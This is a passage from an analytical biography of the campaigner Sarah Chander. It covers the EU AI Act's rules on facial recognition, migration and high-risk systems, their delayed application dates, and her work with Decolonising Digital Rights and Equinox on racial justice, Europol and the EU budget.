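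The coalition wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition, for all users. The Act bans only police use and largely keeps the draft's exceptions, though the one for finding suspects is narrower. That exception now covers 16 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and no longer includes "swindling", which Chander had criticised in 2021.

The final Act dropped Parliament's near-total ban on biometric searches of recorded footage. Under Article 26, police looking for a suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. The search must be linked to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person, but the crime does not have to be serious. These rules protect someone identified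 at a protest much less than the rules on live recognition do.

The coalition won none of the bans it proposed specifically for migration. The Act classifies lie detectors, individual risk assessments and tools for examining asylum claims as high-risk. The high-risk list also covers systems that identify people during migration control, which should include some of the scanners that worried Chander and Smith, but it does not cover systems that forecast migration. The ban on emotion recognition applies only at work and in education, so a border lie detector like iBorderCtrl remains possible. The Act applies to AI in the EU's large migration databases, but existing systems have until the end of 2030 to comply.

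The AI Act kept an exemption that lets companies decide that a system listed as high-risk does not pose a significant risk. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and similar functions, and companies must document their reasons and register the system. They cannot use it for any system that profiles people. This makes the exemption less dangerous than Chander had feared for tools that score individuals, although a regulator still has to notice when a company applies it wrongly.

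The coalition wanted every user of a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights, consult affected people and publish the result. Article 27 of the Act requires an assessment mainly from public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that screens applicants with AI does not have to do an assessment. Users need not publish the full assessment or consult the people affected. Public authorities enter a summary in the EU database, but police and migration authorities do so in a section that the public cannot see.

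**National security.** The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2022, the coalition had proposed exempting only systems outside the scope of EU law. Amnesty International (2023) and the other signatories of the September letter on rights assessments warned that governments could abuse the term "national security", and cited the use of Pegasus spyware against journalists and opposition politicians in some EU countries. The word "exclusively" provides some protection, because the Act still covers systems that police also use to investigate ordinary crime. But outsiders will find it hard to check how an intelligence service uses its software.

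Chander reported that governments defended these exceptions by arguing that AI would help police fight crime and find missing children. A camera network may find an abducted child faster than officers can, and a complete ban would rule out such a search even if a judge approved it. The Act's preamble justifies the national security exception by citing the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states, and the particular operational needs of security services. The treaty argument is strong because the EU cannot give itself powers that the treaties reserve to member states, but it does less to justify keeping police registrations secret, since the Act covers policing.

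The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which campaigns on surveillance and migration, concluded that the Act had created a separate legal framework for police, migration and security authorities, with "unjustified loopholes". This is a fair description of the registration rules and the security exemption, but it leaves out how much the Act restricts live facial recognition compared with having no EU rule on it. EDRi credited the Act with some protections but said it had not put people and their rights first.

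It is difficult to know how much the coalition changed the Act. Parliament adopted several of its demands after long campaigning, but that sequence doesn't prove influence any more than the one in TIME's report on OpenAI does. Others also claim credit. Karen Melchior, a liberal MEP who negotiated for the Renew group in the Legal Affairs Committee, writes in *AI Act* that "we" closed the loopholes on biometric surveillance and ensured that police need a mandate. The Commission's original draft already required a mandate for live recognition, so her account, like any participant's, may overstate her side's influence.

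### What applies in December 2026

Many of these rules are not yet in force. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Euronews (2025) reported that the deadline for systems that analyse CVs, mark exams or assess loans would move from August 2026 to December 2027. Parliament approved the agreed text in June 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline.

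In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Companies would therefore have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The delay also helps companies and authorities that would rather not comply, and people affected by high-risk systems have to wait longer for protection.

| Rules | Date of application |
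|---|---|
| Original bans, including those on predictive policing and live facial recognition | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties to tell people about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as policing, migration, employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
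| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

The bans that Chander helped campaign for already apply, but most of the safeguards for systems that were not banned do not. For example, a police force using a high-risk prediction tool does not yet have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights under Article 27. Even after December 2027, systems already on the market can remain outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. However, the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

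The delay also covers the authorisation rule for searches of recorded footage, because that rule is one of the duties for users of high-risk systems. Until December 2027, national law and data protection rules determine whether police need a court's permission to search old video for a suspect's face.

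## Racial-justice organising and the Equinox Initiative, 2020 to 2026

Alongside her work on the AI Act, Chander helped run a project to change the digital rights field itself, and she co-founded Equinox.

### Decolonising Digital Rights

Nani Jansen Reventlow started the Decolonising Digital Rights process as director of the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), which supports court cases on digital rights in Europe. Chander had used Jansen Reventlow's argument for red lines in her data racism essay. EDRi joined the process as a partner, and Chander led its work. DFF's *Decolonising Digital Rights* uses "decolonising" to mean recognising that racism, sexism and other forms of oppression have roots in colonial history and that present-day structures maintain them.

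In *The First Steps to Decolonise Digital Rights*, Chander (2020) argued that the digital rights field had too few people who were racialised, queer, working class, disabled or from the global south, and that this weakened its work. Campaigners defended a "user" with no particular race, gender or class, and so in practice focused on experiences close to their own.

Her most specific example was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She wrote that it was of limited use against threats to whole groups, such as predictive policing, because it works best for informed individuals who can enforce their own rights. If software sends more patrols to a district, a resident they stop may have no personal record in the system to inspect or correct. The GDPR does not cover police work on crime, but the separate directive that does also relies heavily on individual rights, so her criticism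 applies there too.

The organisers first consulted people outside the field, including groups working on anti-racism, disability and workers' rights. In December 2020, 30 participants met to imagine a better field and invented news headlines for 2040 (Jansen Reventlow and Fernandez, *Envisioning a Decolonised Digital Rights Field*). A few months later, Chander and Laurence Meyer, who led DFF's work on social and racial justice, wrote in *Creating Conditions for a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (2021) that one possible goal was to defund surveillance technology that targets racialised communities and redirect the resources to those communities. They also reported that for many communities the main digital rights issue was getting access to technology at all, or to the electricity to run it.

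The design phase ran from June 2021 to December 2022. About 30 people from roughly 24 organisations formed five working groups on funding, organisational structure, programmes, partnerships and public engagement. Each group wrote a "theory of change" setting out a long-term goal, the present problems and the likely sources of resistance. *Decolonising Digital Rights* (Meyer and Chander, 2021) acknowledges that many participants felt rushed, and one said the group had to "move at the pace of trust". Others warned that people would lose interest if the group spent too long discussing its own process.

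The organisers added in-person meetings, which excluded some people. In EDRi's *Decolonising Digital Rights* (2023), Chander and Meyer wrote that participants with African citizenship faced a long visa process for the final meeting, in Essaouira, Morocco, and that some never received an answer. During that meeting, the group left a restaurant decorated with demeaning images of Black people and had an altercation with its owner and staff. They spent the last day dealing with the incident instead of assembling the programme as planned.

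Meyer and Chander (2023) then wrote up the group's proposals in *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe*. Racial, social and economic justice groups would set priorities for digital rights work at an annual summer school. Funders would redesign their grant-making with their grantees and community experts. Paid "movement doulas" would connect social justice groups with digital rights organisations. Meyer and Chander credited the ideas to all 30 participants, and the draft was not a formal position of EDRi or DFF.

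They also suggested signs that power had shifted, such as pay for the extra work that institutional change requires of marginalised people, and collective decisions about funding. An outsider could check some of these, for example by looking at who sits on a foundation's grants panel. But a field could show all these signs without reducing surveillance.

Chander and Meyer thought EDRi and Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) were not the right organisations to lead the work in the long run. DFF's *Annual Report 2023* announced that the programme would become an autonomous organisation, Weaving Liberation. Weaving Liberation started in 2024, but within DFF, which still describes itself as the host.

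### The founding of Equinox

Equinox's *Meet us* names three co-founders: Chander, Claire Gilder and Alfiaz Vaiya. Gilder specialised in gender equality and human rights policy, and Vaiya had coordinated the European Parliament's anti-racism intergroup. One board member dates her role to 2020, but a speaker for Equinox later told a Council of Europe conference that the group formed in 2021. Equinox launched its first report on 18 March 2021, on the eve of the first EU Anti-Racism Summit.

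The founders saw a political opening in the EU's response to the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told Parliament that "we need to talk about racism". That September, the Commission adopted an anti-racism action plan for 2020 to 2025 and created the post of anti-racism coordinator. Equinox's *Community Agreement* set out the group's aims of influencing how the EU carried out this plan and including the communities it affected. Activists from several countries, including Mamadou Ba of the Portuguese organisation SOS Racismo, formed a steering group. Ba was facing serious threats over his work.

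In Equinox's launch press release, *People of colour-led initiative asks Brussels to ‘fundamentally rethink’ approach* (2021), Chander said that activists who were too critical of the EU institutions risked exclusion and "sometimes even black-listing". She gave no example. She also said that Equinox wanted to work with the EU.

### The first report and the EU action plan

Equinox's *Towards Racial Justice* (2021) names no individual author. It mainly criticises the EU for treating racism as separate incidents to be dealt with by punishing individuals. According to Equinox, EU criminal law on racist violence covered members of the public but not police officers. Anti-racism officials also had little influence over migration policy, which another department handled, even when that policy produced racial inequality.

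Equinox also objected to the Commission dividing its work by community. There were separate coordinators for antisemitism, anti-Muslim hatred and racism, and it was unclear which of them was responsible for, say, a Black Jewish person. Equinox thought this made communities compete for recognition, and wanted the Commission to organise its work around shared problems such as racial profiling and housing discrimination.

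This would suit some problems better than others. A policy on police stops could help Black, Roma and Muslim people at once, but protecting synagogues or ending segregated schooling for Roma children takes more specific knowledge. Equinox accepted that policy had to address the particular harms each community faced, so the dispute was mainly about how to organise the officials.

The third problem was money. Equinox argued that the paperwork for EU grants favoured large organisations, which often had no racialised people in their leadership, and that the rules did not let these organisations pass funds on to grassroots groups. Some governments were also pressuring anti-racist groups. France had ordered the dissolution of the Collectif Contre l'Islamophobie en France, which monitored discrimination against Muslims, and Cyprus had removed the migrant support group KISA from its register of associations.

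Equinox called the EU action plan "a move in the right direction", and many of its 16 recommendations would have made the plan's commitments stronger or more binding:

| Subject | What the EU had done or promised | What Equinox wanted |
|---|---|---|
| National action plans | Encouraged governments to adopt them | Ensure that governments adopt, fund and carry them out |
| New EU laws | Set up a task force to bring equality into all policy areas | Audit every legislative proposal for its effect on racial inequality |
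| EU staff | Promised a diversity office and a staff survey | Publish strategies and yearly anonymous data on racial diversity |

Equinox also wanted a "Racial Justice Review" of existing EU policy on policing, migration, digital technology and other subjects, and steps towards reparation for colonialism and enslavement. In the press release, it also called for anti-discrimination law to be widened to cover racism and brutality by police. The report is vaguer, with only a call for a "comprehensive and intersectional" equality framework, meaning one that covers overlapping forms of discrimination.

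The review was the most ambitious of these ideas because it could have led the EU to change laws that were not about racism. But the Commission would have conducted it, with a public consultation, and so would have judged its own policies. Chander later objected when the AI Act let companies classify their own systems.

### Objections to race-conscious policy

Some European governments and politicians reject policies that refer to race. Equinox described a "backlash", citing a 2018 vote in France's National Assembly to remove the word "race" from the first article of the constitution and German proposals in 2020 to remove it from the Basic Law. One argument for removing the word is that human races do not exist, so a law that names them supports a false idea. Treating the German debate simply as backlash is misleading, because leading Green politicians, including the Black state legislator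 Aminata Touré, had proposed the change so that the constitution would condemn racism without implying that races are real.

Equinox partly answers this objection by defining race as something societies create rather than a biological fact. A police officer can stop a man for looking Roma whether or not the constitution contains the word "race". Official statistics are a harder problem, because someone has to choose the categories and a later government could misuse the records. Making the data anonymous, as Equinox demands, would reduce the risk of misuse, although in a small department a few answers may be enough to identify someone.

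Chander also responded to the critics in *Eurocrats Who Look Like Europe*, an episode of the podcast EU Scream, where she discussed the "moral panic" over critical race theory that had spread to Europe. Critical race theory is an academic tradition from American law schools that studies how laws and institutions maintain racial inequality, even without openly racist rules. In the same episode, the columnist Shada Islam pointed out that the Commission already gave women special consideration for jobs, but not people of colour. This weakens the argument that fair recruitment must ignore group identity, at least when the Commission makes it.

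### From EDRi to director of Equinox

Chander worked with Equinox outside her job at EDRi for about three years, then probably changed jobs in the first half of 2024. An EDRi press release still listed her as Senior Policy Adviser on 9 December 2023, just after negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The conference page *Sarah Chander* lists her under Equinox for a session on 12 June 2024 about organising around the Act's implementation. EIGE, the EU's gender equality institute, described her as Equinox's director that year.

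As director, she coordinates advocacy, coalition-building and the organisation's structure. Equinox lists four other staff members, including Alyna Smith, who, while at PICUM, wrote with Chander about AI and migration. Gilder and Vaiya now sit on the board.

### "Care, not control"

Equinox's aims have changed since 2021. In *About us*, on an early version of its website, Equinox promised to change laws and institutions "to ensure the full participation and inclusion" of racialised communities. It now calls itself a "queer, feminist, racial justice organisation" and wants to move power and public money from policing, migration control and surveillance to care and social provision. It also wants systems of safety "outside of carceral institutions", a term that generally covers prisons, police and detention centres.

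The change is less abrupt than the two websites suggest, at least for Chander. She and Meyer proposed defunding surveillance technology in the same month that Equinox launched. That first report already criticised Frontex, the EU border agency, and drew on the prison abolitionist Ruth Wilson Gilmore's definition of racism. But it mostly recommended making the EU institutions fairer and better informed, while Equinox now wants some of them to have less money and power.

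The reasoning resembles Chander's earlier objection to "trustworthy" predictive policing. Even if the system for choosing whom to deport is unbiased, people are still deported. This argument is more convincing for border surveillance than for policing in general, because racialised people may also want police protection from crime. Equinox's *Care not Control* summarises its report *Who Protects Us from the Police?*, which deals with police brutality and the lack of accountability for it. Those problems are a reason to control the police more strictly, but someone could accept the whole report and still want officers to answer emergency calls.

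### Migration and Europol

Equinox does much of this work through coalitions. With the Greek Forum of Migrants and the Berlin-based International Women* Space, it is building the Migrant Justice Community of Practice, a group of organisations led by migrants and racialised people. After von der Leyen endorsed offshore detention centres, migrant-led organisations wrote to EU leaders to oppose them.

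Equinox also helps coordinate #ProtectNotSurveil, which grew out of the AI Act coalition's working group on migration. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Chander argued that Europe spends so much on surveillance technology in policing and migration because its institutions treat racialised people as a security threat. Her explanation fits the AI Act's different standards for migration authorities, but it does not rule out other causes, such as industry lobbying, which her colleagues in the coalition also blame. She wanted the coalition to become more accountable to migrant-led groups, and admitted it had "a long way to go".

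In February 2025, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition used EDRi's *Protect Not Surveil position paper* (2025) to call for the complete rejection of a proposal to expand the powers of Europol, the EU's police agency. The Commission wanted Europol to lead the fight against migrant smuggling, and said smugglers were involved in more than 90% of irregular journeys to the EU. The coalition called the evidence for that figure flimsy. In its separate paper on smuggling law, Equinox argued that the EU should stop criminalising migration and address the causes of harm on migration routes. Safe legal routes would probably reduce demand for smugglers, but people who did not qualify could still pay to cross.

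The campaign to stop the proposal appears to have failed, since Statewatch referred in April 2026 to the "recent reform" of Europol's regulation and warned that the changes would probably weaken oversight. The coalition published its Europol paper collectively, and Chander is not named as its author.

### Technology and the EU budget

For its newest technology project, which goes beyond individual AI systems, Equinox formed the Tech Infrastructure Coalition with the Institute for Technology in the Public Interest, whose co-founders include Seda Gürses, co-author of *Beyond Debiasing*. CAMRI's *Miriyam Aouragh secures €288,500 AI Collaborative grant as part of a coalition* (2025) describes a two-year project on how the EU's security and "digital competitiveness" policies are changing states and economies. The partners plan to develop alternatives with activists and affected communities. The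 project takes up the question of how much public money should go into building AI systems, which the AI Act largely left open because it sorts systems by risk.

Chander has made the argument about money most directly in statements on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. After the Commission published its €2 trillion proposal in July 2025, she called it "a war budget under another name" in a statement from Equinox. She said the EU should "divest from the war economy" and pay for peace and social protection. Equinox also criticised subsidies to arms companies that supplied Israel and plans to "fully digitalise border control management" using AI. It did not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the main reason many EU governments give for spending more on defence.

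When Parliament's budget committee adopted its position on 15 April 2026, Chander said that the budget was "being steadily militarised" and that MEPs had missed a chance to challenge this. Equinox reported in its press release that the share for the "social model and quality of life" would fall from about 65% to 45%, while that for competitiveness, property and security would rise from 17% to around 30%.

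A smaller share of the budget would not necessarily mean less money for social spending. The current share, 65% of about €1.2 trillion, is €780 billion, and the new share would be worth €900 billion, or 15% more. Prices would also rise by about 15% over seven years at 2% annual inflation, so on these figures social spending would stay roughly level in real terms. Individual programmes could still lose money, and the figures support Chander's point that most of the growth would go elsewhere.

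The EU also has a limited amount to redistribute. Equinox puts the proposed spending on borders, internal security, asylum and migration at €81 billion over seven years, or about €26 a year for each person in the EU. National governments pay for most policing and welfare, so moving all of this money would not transform social services. Losing it would affect Frontex and the companies that sell border technology much more.

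Equinox has continued to work on ordinary EU anti-racism policy. In March 2025 it signed a joint statement with ENAR, Amnesty International and others, published by Human Rights Watch (2025). The signatories asked the EU to let marginalised communities lead the design of anti-racism policy, which had been one of Equinox's demands at its launch. In January 2026, the European Commission's *New anti-racism strategy pushes for equality for all* (2026) presented the successor to the action plan. ENAR responded that the strategy still needed binding legal protection against police violence and failed to address the growing pressure on anti-racist organisations, both problems Equinox had raised in 2021.
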